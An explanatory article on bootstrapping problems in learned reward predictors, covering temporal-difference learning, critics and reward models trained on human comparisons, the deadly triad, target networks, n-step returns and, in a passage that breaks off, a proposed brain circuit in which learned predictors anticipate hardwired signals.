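# Bootstrapping problems in learned reward predictors

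## Reward predictors and where the circularity lies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, using numbers that measure how well things went. Many such programs contain a second learner, a reward predictor, which estimates how good a situation, an action or an answer is, and other parts of the program learn from those estimates. A new predictor is typically a neural network with random settings, so its first estimates carry no information. Its training data also often comes from its own output or from behaviour it has steered. Bootstrapping problems are the difficulties that result.

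Suppose a program learns Go by playing it. The program has only the list of legal moves, and nobody comments on its play. After the last move, a few lines of code score the board and return +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Every earlier move earns 0. These numbers are rewards. A reward is a number, supplied by the environment or by fixed code or circuitry, that measures how good an event is.

The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on. Later rewards often count for less, as in the definition that Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used for a program that learned video games from the pixels on the screen:

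$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

Here $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that only the immediate reward matters when $\gamma = 0$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, later rewards count for more. For the Go program with $\gamma = 1$, the return from every position is the final result. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a win fifty moves away counts for about 0.61 of its full value.

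The policy is the part of the program that chooses the moves. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy, which here is a whole game. The word is used the same way in language model training. In *Rewards as Labels* (2026), the policy writes a group of complete answers to one prompt, and each answer is a rollout that receives a 0 or a 1.

A value function, or critic, is a learned predictor of the average return the current policy will get from a given position. Older chess programs used a similar evaluation function, which gave each board position a numeric score for how good it was (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*), but a critic learns its scores from experience. If the Go program wins 70% of its games from some position and loses the rest, the correct value of that position is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The correct value might be 0.9 for a stronger player, so it changes as the policy improves.

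Suppose the programmers also want games from which beginners can learn. No code measures that, but people can look at two games and pick the more instructive one. A reward model is a learned predictor of the judgement that a person or a checking procedure would give. Engineers often call its output a reward too, so *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on training language models, divides rewards into those that a deterministic program computes and those that a learned model estimates. The division matters here because a learned estimate can be wrong in ways that a count of the board cannot.

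### Why train a predictor when a reward exists

Strictly speaking, a critic is optional, because the code at the end of the game already returns the true result. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) compares two common algorithms for training language models. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a learned critic, while group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic and instead compares the scores of several answers to the same prompt. People add a predictor because the reward is late, rare, or too expensive to collect.

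The usual reason for using a critic is that rewards arrive late. A game of Go may run to two hundred moves, and the program receives one number for all of them. In the Atari games, the gap between an action and its reward could reach thousands of steps. Working out which actions deserve the credit is called the credit assignment problem, which *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky. If the Go program blunders at move 40 and wins anyway, a policy that learns from the result alone will repeat the blunder along with everything else. An accurate critic would show a drop in estimated value at move 40. *StarCraft II* (2017), which introduced a strategy game as a test for learning programs, likewise argues that a good value function can indicate which nearby states are worth reaching long before the game ends.

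Rare rewards are harder to deal with. A beginner who plays only masters loses every game, and a reward of −1 each time doesn't show which losing games were better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same difficulty in language models that train on problems with checkable answers, where the reward is less noisy than human opinion but positive signals may be scarce. A critic alone doesn't solve this, because a critic trained only on losses will predict a loss everywhere. Once a few wins have occurred, it helps by raising its predictions for the positions that led to them and for similar positions.

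The main reason to train a reward model is that human feedback is expensive. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train simulated robots and Atari players on human judgement. Their programs needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, more than they could pay people to watch. So they asked people to compare pairs of clips one to two seconds long, trained a reward model on the answers, and used that model to train the policy. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment, which reduced the feedback needed by roughly three orders of magnitude. On eight simulated robot tasks, the policy performed nearly as well with 700 comparisons as it did with the true reward.

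The reward model in that experiment replaced the human judge more than 99% of the time. A critic is normally used alongside the actual reward, so the result of the next finished game can reveal its mistakes. Because a reward model takes the place of the judge, its mistakes stay hidden unless people keep judging.

### Target, data and use

A reward predictor can depend on itself through its training target, its training data, or the way a policy uses it. A system may have any one of these dependencies without the others, and each causes harm in a different way.

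Suppose the Go critic rates the position before move 40 at 0.1 and the position after the opponent's reply at 0.5, with no reward in between. Temporal-difference (TD) learning moves the 0.1 towards the 0.5 without waiting for the game to finish. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines bootstrapping as updating estimates with other learned estimates in place of complete returns. The 0.5 is a bootstrapped target, and in a new network it is as arbitrary as the 0.1. Mnih and colleagues contrast this with ordinary supervised learning, where the targets are fixed from the outset. Here the targets change whenever the network's weights do, and the final count is the only number that the network did not produce.

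Circularity can arise in the data even when the labels are sound, because the predictor influences which examples it gets. Mnih and colleagues give the example of a program whose estimates favour moving left, so that most of its training samples come from the left-hand side. If the estimates then come to favour moving right, the samples will switch too. They warn that such loops can leave the network stuck with poor settings or make its estimates diverge.

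Yet a loop through the data can also help. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, starts with random parameters and learns from games it plays against itself. Its network guides the search that picks the moves, and so shapes every game in its own training set. But the network learns its value estimate from each game's final result, so no estimate enters the label. According to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), the search makes each new batch of games slightly better than those already in the training set, and the data improve along with the network.

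Cutting the loop can even make things worse. In one test, Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the beginning of training. On the tennis-like game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies went on indefinitely. The labels correctly described the play of an early policy, but the policy had since moved into situations that no label covered.

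Circularity in use arises when a policy learns from a predictor that is not yet accurate. In Go, for example, a random critic might rate corner openings very poorly. The policy then stops playing them, so few later games can correct the rating. Ordinary noise tends to average out as long as the program keeps trying everything, but a move that the policy has abandoned gets no further trials. Christiano and colleagues guarded against this in their Atari experiments. They collected comparisons of clips from an untrained policy, then trained the reward model on them for 200 epochs (passes through the data) before the policy began to learn. They wrote that the policy might otherwise learn something bad from an untrained predictor and never unlearn it.

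The three dependencies fall differently on different predictors.

| Predictor | Target | Data | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | Circular under TD learning; not circular if the labels are results of finished games | Circular once the critic influences which moves the program plays | Circular if critic and policy start learning together |
| Reward model trained on human labels | Not circular: people supply the labels | Circular if people judge behaviour that the model has shaped | Circular if the policy starts before the model is accurate |
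| System that grades itself | Circular where its own verdicts train its grading | Circular: it grades its own answers and learns from the grades | Circular from the first update, unless the grading was already good |

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes the classical recipe for language models, in which engineers fit the reward model to human preference pairs and only then train the policy on its scores. Because of this order, the policy never learns from a wholly untrained reward model, but it may still learn from one that is accurate on the answers in those pairs and wrong about the new answers the policy produces.

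Self-grading is the least protected case. People use it when nothing better is available. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), for example, addresses tasks where exact reference answers are missing or insufficient, so the reward must come from the prompt and the candidate answer alone. A Go program that graded itself would decide after each game whether it had won. If it always decided that it had, its verdicts would be consistent, but the policy would learn nothing from them.

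The self-grading Go program lacks a grounding signal, which is a training signal whose value does not depend on the predictor's own output. Many researchers call it ground truth. The count of the final board qualifies because, although the critic may have helped to bring about that position, its estimates do not change the count. A person's comparison of two clips also qualifies, even though people make mistakes, because a grounding signal can be noisy or wrong as long as it is independent of the predictor's output. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such mistakes by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time.

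### Judging afterwards and predicting beforehand

Grounding signals can be very crude, which is the main reason the scheme works. In Go, predicting the final count at move 40 takes a great deal of skill, even though counting the final board takes none.

Telling who won a finished game of *StarCraft II* takes no expertise, but predicting the winner during the game is difficult. Professional commentators often failed to do so, even though they could see the whole game, including what each player hides from the other. A network given a single frame of what one player sees predicted the winner correctly 65% of the time by the fifteenth minute, and its accuracy improved as the game went on. These results are from 2017, so they illustrate the difficulty of the task better than the limits of present systems.

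A rule for judging finished games has to handle only one kind of event and can ignore how it came about, whereas a critic network that predicts the result has to connect features of an early position with an outcome that depends on many choices still to come. The critic can learn this connection from data because the result of each finished game labels all the positions that led to it. A two-hundred-move game yields about two hundred pairs of position and result. Any single pair is weak evidence, since the winner may have been losing until the opponent blundered. But if training minimises the squared error over many games, the best available estimate for a given sort of position is the average result from positions of that sort, which is the expected return. The critic thus learns from the games which shapes are strong and which groups of stones will survive, although the counting code contains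 none of this knowledge.

So the predictor's skill isn't limited by the skill of the signal that trains it. Mnih and colleagues recount that TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, reached a superhuman level through reinforcement learning and self-play. In one proposed account of the brain, innate reactions play a similar role to the training signal. Hardwired circuitry registers pain or food when it arrives, and learned circuits come to anticipate it.

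Human judges have the same advantage of hindsight. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 human comparisons, collected in under an hour. Recognising a backflip is far easier than demonstrating one by controlling the robot's joints by hand.

Hindsight helps only if whoever judges the outcome can see it. On the Atari game Q*bert, the program trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, and the researchers suspected that the short clips were confusing to evaluate. Outcomes are even harder to judge for much of what people want from language models. *What Broke & Why* advises engineers to make a task checkable by a program wherever they can, but concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that even where a checker exists, it usually captures a narrow notion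 of quality. Someone who receives a fluent but mistaken answer may need weeks to discover the mistake, and until then can offer no better signal than the model's own estimate.

Working systems differ widely in how many grounding signals they use and when. AlphaZero receives a true result for every game. Christiano and colleagues used only hundreds or thousands of human comparisons and collected most of them early, with the labeling rate falling by about half each time the number of training steps doubled. Anyone who builds such a system, or wants to explain how an animal's brain manages it, has to establish what must come from outside the predictor, how much of it, and when.

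## How an outside reward corrects a predictor trained on its own estimates

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is the clearest example of a predictor training on its own output. Its mathematics shows what an outside reward contributes and when that is enough to correct the predictor.

The simplest version of the rule that moves the Go critic's 0.1 towards the next position's 0.5 is TD(0), which *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of a standard textbook, writes in essentially this form:

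$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,\big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ (in Go, the position on the board), $V(s_t)$ is its current estimated value, $r_t$ is the reward on leaving it, and $s_{t+1}$ is the next state. The discount factor is $\gamma$, as before. The step size $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The sum $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$ is the bootstrapped target, and the whole bracket is the TD error. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma = 1$ and no reward on the move, the Go critic's estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.14.

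The chapter illustrates the rule with a drive home, where the value of a situation is the number of minutes still to go. A driver leaves the highway expecting 15 more minutes. Ten minutes later she is stuck behind a truck and expects another 10. The TD target for the earlier estimate is 10 + 10 = 20 minutes, so she can already tell that 15 was too low. If she waits until she gets home, she learns that the true figure was 23. A method that waits for the complete return is called a Monte Carlo method. The target of 20 was also too low, but it was closer than the original 15 because ten of its minutes were measured and only ten were estimated.

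The true values satisfy a condition of the same shape. A return is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state, and taking averages on both sides gives the Bellman equation:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r_t + \gamma V^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) \,\big|\, s_t = s\,\big]$$

$V^{\pi}(s)$ is the true value of state $s$ under the policy $\pi$. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the actions the policy may take and the states that may follow, and the bar restricts that average to visits to $s$. There is one such equation for each state. TD(0) adjusts the estimates towards satisfying all of them, so a predictor that starts from random numbers can be wrong in the long run only if other values also satisfy the equations, or if the adjustments don't converge to a solution.

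### What happens without any reward

In a process that never ends and gives no reward, every true value is 0. If a single state leads back to itself and its estimate starts at 5, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ each update multiplies the estimate by 0.99. The estimate is about 1.8 after 100 updates and about 0.03 after 500. With several states, a low estimate may rise for a while towards a higher neighbour, but the largest cannot rise, because no target exceeds 0.9 times its size. Eventually all the estimates shrink to zero. The predictor is then perfectly accurate and its random starting values no longer matter, but it cannot help a policy choose between actions because it gives every state the same value.

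Without discounting, even that correction disappears. If every reward in an endless process is 0 and every estimate is 7, then every target is 0 + 7 and every TD error is zero. The same holds for any other constant, so the estimates are consistent with each other and further training doesn't change them.

The constant the predictor ends up with is arbitrary. Suppose two states alternate forever, with estimates of 2 and 8 and a step size of 0.5. If the program first updates the state rated 2, that estimate moves to 5, the other then moves to 6.5, and both converge to 6. If it first updates the state rated 8, both converge to 4. The result depends only on the initial guesses and the order of the updates.

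A reward restricts which values a predictor can consistently assign. If a single state loops back to itself with a reward of 1 at every step and $\gamma = 0.9$, its value must satisfy $V = 1 + 0.9V$, so $V = 10$. A terminal state also restricts the values. Nothing can follow it, so its value is 0 by definition, and the program fixes it at 0 instead of training it. The target for the state just before it is then the last reward alone, which doesn't depend on the critic's estimates. A critic that rates every state at 7 therefore has an error there unless that reward is 7.

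Mathematicians call fixed values of this kind boundary conditions. The Bellman equation specifies how neighbouring values must relate, and the boundary conditions determine the one set of values that also matches reality.

### Why a bad start wears off

The proof that the initial guesses stop mattering is short if the program keeps a table with a separate entry for every state and $\gamma$ is below 1. Imagine a full update, which replaces every entry at once with the average of its target. Subtract the Bellman equation from that update. The reward appears in both, so it cancels:

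$$V_{\text{new}}(s) - V^{\pi}(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,V(s_{t+1}) - V^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) \,\big|\, s_t = s\,\big]$$

On the left is the new error in state $s$. On the right is $\gamma$ times an average of old errors, and an average cannot be larger than the largest thing in it. Therefore

$$\max_s \big|V_{\text{new}}(s) - V^{\pi}(s)\big| \;\le\; \gamma\,\max_s \big|V(s) - V^{\pi}(s)\big|$$

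An update with this property is a contraction. After $k$ full updates, the largest error is at most $\gamma^k$ times its starting value. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 22 updates with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 230 with $\gamma = 0.99$. Even reducing an error from a million to one takes only about 130 updates at $\gamma = 0.9$. The same argument shows that the Bellman equation has only one solution. If two different tables both satisfied it, a full update would have to leave both unchanged and also shrink the gap between them, which is impossible.

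The reward determines where the estimates end up, and the discount factor limits how long the initial error can last. The estimates therefore still end up correct when rewards are rare, provided the averages in the update are exact.

In practice, TD(0) uses one next state at a time, which may be an unusual one, and moves its estimate only part of the way toward the target. For a fixed policy, with estimates stored in a table, it still converges to the true values as long as the program keeps visiting every state and reduces the step size at a suitable rate. With a small constant step size, the estimates are right on average but keep fluctuating. A similar guarantee holds without discounting if every episode under the policy eventually ends.

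### The reward travels backwards one state at a time

A small random walk, a common textbook exercise, shows how the correction spreads. Five states, A to E, stand in a row. Every episode starts in C and moves left or right with equal probability until it falls off one of the ends. Falling off the right end gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. Rewards are not discounted, so the true value of a state is the probability of leaving on the right after starting from that state.

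According to the Bellman equation, each state's value is the average of its two neighbours' values. For the three states in the middle, any evenly spaced set of numbers satisfies this, including 0.5 everywhere. Falling off the left end is worth 0 and falling off the right end is worth 1, so the only values that satisfy the equation for all five states are 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6.

Suppose all estimates start at 0.5, the step size is 0.1, and the first episode ends on the left. Each move between two states has a target of 0.5 and an error of zero. Only the last move, from A off the end, has a target of 0, and it lowers A's estimate from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.45.

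In this example, the next two episodes go straight from C through B and A to the left end, and the fourth goes straight from C through D and E to the right end.

| Estimates | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After episode 1 (left) | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After episode 2 (left) | 0.405 | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After episode 3 (left) | 0.3645 | 0.486 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
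| After episode 4 (right) | 0.3645 | 0.486 | 0.49955 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| True values | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.833 |

In the second episode, the estimate for B changes because the estimate for its neighbour A has changed. The estimate for C first changes in the third episode, by a twentieth of one percent. The effect of the result shrinks as it moves backwards because each state passes on only a fraction of its own change. With a step size of 0.1, the estimates take about 100 episodes to get as close to the true values as they will get.

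A Monte Carlo learner would have been quicker at first. After one straight walk to the left, it would have lowered its estimates for A, B and C to 0.45 together. But the estimate for C was already correct at 0.5, so that change would have made it worse. Averaged over 100 repetitions, TD(0) had consistently lower errors than the Monte Carlo method on this task.

Learning from its own estimates can also improve a predictor's forecasts. Suppose a program has eight recorded episodes. One went from state X to state Y and ended with no reward. The other seven began in Y and ended immediately, six of them with a reward of 1. Y was visited eight times and led to a reward six times, so its estimate should be 6/8, or 0.75. A Monte Carlo method estimates X at 0, because the only recorded visit to X earned nothing. TD(0), run repeatedly over the same records until its estimates settle, puts X at 0.75,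 because X always led to Y. If what happens next depends only on the current state, 0.75 is the better forecast. It relies on the predictor's own estimate of Y, which includes the recorded rewards from the seven episodes without X.

### How much of the target comes from the predictor

TD(0) and Monte Carlo learning are the two ends of a range. An n-step return uses the first $n$ observed rewards and only then falls back on an estimate:

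$$G_t^{(n)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^{n} V(s_{t+n})$$

The predictor's own output is now weighted by $\gamma^n$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that weight is 0.99 for one step, 0.90 for ten and 0.37 for a hundred. The contraction argument still holds with $\gamma^n$ in place of $\gamma$, so the worst error of the average target shrinks faster as $n$ grows. If the episode ends within the $n$ steps, the target contains no estimate. In the straight walk from C to the left end, a two-step method would change A and B after the first episode, and a three-step method would change all three.

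Longer returns are noisier because a ten-step return includes the randomness of ten moves, while a one-step target includes that of only one. *SACn* (2025), which adds n-step returns to a common policy-learning algorithm, describes the choice of $n$ as a trade-off between this variance and a bias that lasts until the value function has converged. The bias is the bootstrapping problem, since every target that ends before the episode does includes the critic's estimate, which is arbitrary at first. In a longer, 19-state version of the random walk, intermediate values of $n$ gave lower errors than either extreme.

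Eligibility traces mix returns of all lengths. A program that uses them keeps a temporary number, the trace, for every state. It raises the trace when it visits the state and multiplies it by $\gamma\lambda$ at each later step, where $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Whenever a TD error occurs, the program changes all the estimates in proportion to their traces. In the first straight walk to the left, with $\lambda = 0.8$ and no discounting, the only TD error is the −0.5 at the end. The traces are then 1 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.64 for C, so the estimates fall to 0.45, 0.46 and 0.468.

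This is close to training on the λ-return, a weighted average in which the one-step return has weight $1-\lambda$, the two-step return $(1-\lambda)\lambda$, and so on. *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as a dial from one-step TD at 0 to the Monte Carlo return at 1. Generalised advantage estimation, a standard tool for training policies, uses the same kind of weighting.

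The differences become large when the reward is far away. Suppose a program repeatedly walks a corridor of 200 states, keeps its estimates in a table, and finds the only reward at the far end. There is no discounting.

| Method | Target | Share of the first state's target that is the predictor's own, on the first walk | When the reward first affects the first state |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD(0) | Next reward and next estimate | All of it | 200th walk |
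| 10-step return | Ten rewards and the estimate after them | All of it | 20th walk |
| Traces, $\lambda = 0.99$ | Weighted mix of all lengths | About 86% | First walk, at about 14% strength |
| Monte Carlo | All rewards to the end | None | First walk, at full strength |

Monte Carlo learning easily does better in this comparison, but the corridor suits it unusually well. Nothing in the corridor is random, so the complete return has no noise, and every walk reaches the end. In a game of Go, the result depends on two hundred moves by two players, so the return is noisy. Some tasks never end, and in others a bad policy may go in circles, so a Monte Carlo learner would never get its first return.

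### Where the guarantee fails

Go has too many positions to store in a table, so a critic network has to estimate the value of unfamiliar positions from a limited set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. This method, function approximation, lets the critic generalise because each parameter affects many positions. But a step in the proof no longer holds, because the program can't change one estimate without changing others.

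The smallest example has two states and one parameter $w$. The estimate for the first state is $w$ and for the second it is $2w$. The first state always leads to the second, and there is no reward anywhere, so both true values are 0 and $w = 0$ would give them exactly. Start with $w = 10$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, and update only the first state. Its estimate is 10 and its target is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, so $w$ rises by a tenth of the difference, to 10.98. But that also raises the second estimate, to 21.96, and the next TD error is 10.8 where the first was 9.8. In general,

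$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(2\gamma w - w) = \big[1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\big]\,w$$

If $\gamma$ is greater than 1/2, the bracket is greater than 1 and $w$ grows without limit from any starting value other than zero. After 100 updates, $w$ is about 115,000. A smaller step size only slows the growth.

Suppose that the episode ends after the second state and that the program now trains on this final step too. The target there is 0, so the error is $-2w$. The second estimate changes twice as fast as $w$, so the learning rule for shared parameters multiplies the step by 2, and $w$ falls by 0.1 × 2 × 2w = 0.4w. One pass through both states multiplies $w$ by 1.098 and then by 0.6, or about 0.66 in total, so $w$ shrinks toward 0 over repeated passes. The estimates grew without limit earlier because the program never trained on the final step.

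That gap arises easily in practice with off-policy learning, where a program learns about one policy from data that another policy produced. In the second state, the other policy may take actions that the policy of interest never would. The program skips those steps because they provide no information about the policy of interest, but it still trains on the step that leads to that state.

Even if it skips nothing, the program can go wrong by training on states in the wrong proportions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a version where the second state leads back to itself forever, again with zero reward and a discount factor of 0.99. A program following that process would pass through the first state once and then stay in the second. With the estimates $w$ and $2w$, each update in the second state would shrink $w$ by 0.4%. If the program trains on both states equally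 often, each 0.4% decrease is accompanied by a 9.8% increase, and $w$ still grows without limit.

The failure comes from combining function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, which researchers call the deadly triad. Removing any one of them prevents the failure in this example. With a table of separate estimates, raising the first would not change the second. With Monte Carlo returns, the target would be 0 whatever the value of $w$. On-policy data would include steps out of the second state as often as the policy takes them. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, notes that TD(0) with on-policy data converges to a good approximation when the critic is linear, meaning its estimates are weighted sums of fixed features. He attributes the divergence to the lack of a fixed objective, since the targets change with the critic's parameters.

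Divergence can also occur with more parameters than the single one in the two-state example. A well-known counterexample by Leemon Baird has seven states, two actions and eight parameters, more than enough to represent the true values of zero exactly. The parameters still diverge at any positive step size, even when the program uses full updates with no sampling noise.

*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) splits the condition for stable TD learning into an off-policy part and a part that comes from the network's nonlinearity. The nonlinear part vanishes for linear critics, but for neural networks it can fail even when the data are on-policy, so discarding old data doesn't fully prevent instability.

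These results show that divergence can happen, but engineers have often ignored them without running into trouble. DQN, the Atari program of Mnih and colleagues, combined all three ingredients. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) points out that DQN still learned to play many of the games, and investigates when the triad does harm.

### Target networks

Part of the explanation for DQN's success is a device that its developers added in a 2015 version, the target network. DQN learns a Q-function, which estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. It keeps a second, older copy of the network and computes the targets from that copy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the target as

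$$y = r + \gamma\,(1-d)\,\max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^{-})$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, the maximum is the old copy's highest estimate for any action in that state, and $\theta^{-}$ are the old copy's parameters. The number $d$ is 1 if the episode has ended and 0 otherwise, so only the reward is left at the end of an episode. After a fixed number of steps, the program overwrites the old copy with the current network. Other algorithms use a soft update, which blends a little of the current network into the copy at every step. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) traces this update to DDPG, an algorithm for continuous control.

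The targets stay fixed between refreshes, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the result as a series of separate regression tasks, each with a slowly changing stock of examples. Fixed targets prevent an update from immediately changing the target it is moving toward, but they don't supply information missing from the data. In the two-state example with $w = 10$, a frozen copy holds the first state's target at 19.8, and $w$ settles there. The next two refreshes raise the target to 39.2 and then 77.6. $w$ still grows without bound, but in jumps, and no refresh interval prevents this as long as the program never trains on the second state.

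So a target network helps when the loop runs too fast, but it can't help when each round makes the error larger. Consistent with this, *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* proves that, for linear critics, waiting long enough between refreshes (or blending slowly enough) leads to the exact solution of the approximate Bellman equation, but only if the matrices that govern the updates meet certain conditions.

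The delay also makes the old copy slow to pass on new rewards. Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026), in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, call this a trade-off between stability and recency. Their method gives more weight to the examples on which the old and current networks agree. It raised the median peak score on a set of ten Atari games by 38%, with under 4% more computing time. Such a large gain from such a small change suggests that out-of-date targets had been holding the standard algorithms back considerably.

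### Stable critics without a target network

The delay may be unnecessary. Gallici and colleagues proved that TD learning converges, even with off-policy data and a nonlinear network, if the network uses layer normalisation and a penalty on large parameters. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers inside a layer so that they have the same average and spread for every input.

The two-state example roughly shows why this works. In that example, $w$ grew because the second state's feature was twice as large as the first's. If rescaling made the two features equal, both estimates would be $w$, and each update would multiply $w$ by 0.999 instead of 1.098. The critic could then no longer tell the two states apart, but a real network has many features per state and can still distinguish states by the pattern of those features.

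Their algorithm, PQN, has no target network or large store of old experience, and collects fresh data from many copies of the environment at once. It converged on Baird's counterexample, where the same method without the regularisation failed. On Atari it was competitive with Rainbow, a much more elaborate descendant of DQN, and trained up to 50 times faster than DQN. The researchers acknowledge that although their proof shows the estimates settle, they may not settle at the true values.

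PQN also bootstraps less than DQN did. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025), which builds a new network design on PQN, explains that PQN trains on λ-returns, whereas DQN used one-step targets. Observed reward therefore makes up a larger share of PQN's targets, and it is hard to say how much of its stability in practice comes from this and how much from the normalisation.

Other researchers have dropped stored experience altogether, so that the program learns from each step once and then discards it. Eligibility traces suit this setting because they spread a reward backwards without storing past states. However, one unusual step may change the network too much. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) describes how an earlier algorithm, Stream Q(λ), combines traces with layer normalisation and an optimiser that caps the size of each update. *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* instead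 sets the step size according to how much the prediction should change, and reports results that often match those of methods that store experience. Elelimy and White (2026), in *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested four algorithms with traces. In most environments, these matched or outperformed PPO, which learns from a buffer of recent data.

The evidence for this approach is good but not uniform. *Squeezing More from the Stream* itself brings back target networks and a small buffer, on the grounds that a device learning on the spot can support them. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) notes that earlier work trained real robots from scratch to reach for targets and navigate, but that walking on four legs and handling objects remained harder and less efficient to learn this way.

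### Long tasks and small errors

Stability is not the same as accuracy, and on long tasks a perfectly stable critic can be badly wrong. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, explain why with a short calculation. Take a chain of $H$ steps without discounting, where the value at the end is known. Call the critic's disagreement with its own one-step target at step $t$ the residual $e_t$, and its error against the true value $\epsilon_t$. Since the true values satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, $e_t = \epsilon_t - \epsilon_{t+1}$, and adding these up to the end gives

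$$\epsilon_t = \sum_{\tau=t}^{H-1} e_{\tau}$$

The error in an early state's estimate is thus the sum of all the residuals after it. Training makes each residual small, but the loss measures only their typical size. Over 1,000 steps, residuals of 0.01 add up to 10 if they all have the same sign, but typically to about 0.3 if their signs are random and independent. The reward at the end still grounds the estimates, but it is 1,000 steps from the first state, and the estimate at each step may be slightly off.

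*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) found this build-up in experiments with DQN on recorded data. One-step learning produced large errors in the Q-function on long tasks. Using a bigger network or a smaller learning rate did little or nothing to reduce these errors. Using n-step returns helped considerably more, because residuals add up over fewer bootstrapping steps.

Longer returns have a drawback with old data, however. As *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) explains, an n-step return assumes that the policy will go on behaving as the data did for several more steps, although the point of learning was to behave better. Xu and colleagues put the two effects into one approximate formula for the error in the first state:

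$$\text{error}^2 \approx \frac{H}{n}\,L + \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)^2 H^2 \bar{A}^2$$

$L$ is the average squared residual, and $\bar{A}$ is how much worse, on average, the recorded actions are than the policy's own. With 1,000 steps and residuals of 0.01, as before, and assuming that $L$ stays the same when $n$ changes, one-step targets give an error of about 0.32. Ten-step targets reduce it to about 0.13 if the recorded actions are worse by 0.0001 each, but increase it to about 0.91 if they are worse by 0.001 each. So the right length depends on the quality of the data, and it can vary within a single recording. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) gives an example where a fixed length of three steps keeps the program from finding the best behaviour.

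The methods proposed in 2026 choose the length case by case. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* keeps the one-step target and uses longer stretches of data to detect and correct estimates that are inconsistent with them. Xu and colleagues extend a target through a recorded action only if the critic rates that action at least as highly as the best of several alternatives sampled from a model of the recorded behaviour. Otherwise, the target stops there and uses an estimate. On a combination lock, a chain of states where one action moves forward and the other returns to the start, their method had the lowest value errors at every length. One-step learning accumulated errors, and fixed n-step learning failed when the data contained bad actions. Their method also performed better than both on long simulated control tasks.

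Most of the targets in those experiments still covered only one or a few steps, so the gain came from choosing which ones to extend. But the critic's own estimates determine that choice. At the start of training its ranking of actions is arbitrary, so the rule will extend some targets through bad actions and cut others short at good ones. The method reduces how often the critic's output enters its own targets, but that output now also determines how much of the recorded reward each target can use.

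## Hardwired signals in the brain: a proposed circuit and the evidence

Animals learn to anticipate food, pain and danger without anyone writing scoring code for them. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, proposes that the hypothalamus and brainstem, deep in the brain, do the job of that code. Their circuits respond innately to important events, such as food in the mouth, and other parts of the brain learn to predict those responses. Byrnes first published the model in 2022 and revised it several times in 2026. He explains in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that he did so partly because many readers had struggled to follow its central circuit.

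### A short-term predictor in a loop

The circuit contains a learning component that Byrnes calls a short-term predictor. It computes a prediction from context signals, which may include sights, sounds, plans and current thoughts. A moment later, a supervisor signal supplies the value the prediction should have had, and the predictor adjusts its connections to come closer next time. In Byrnes's example, a golfer hears someone yell "Fore!" and half a second later gets hit in the face. If this happens often enough, the golfer starts to flinch at the yell.

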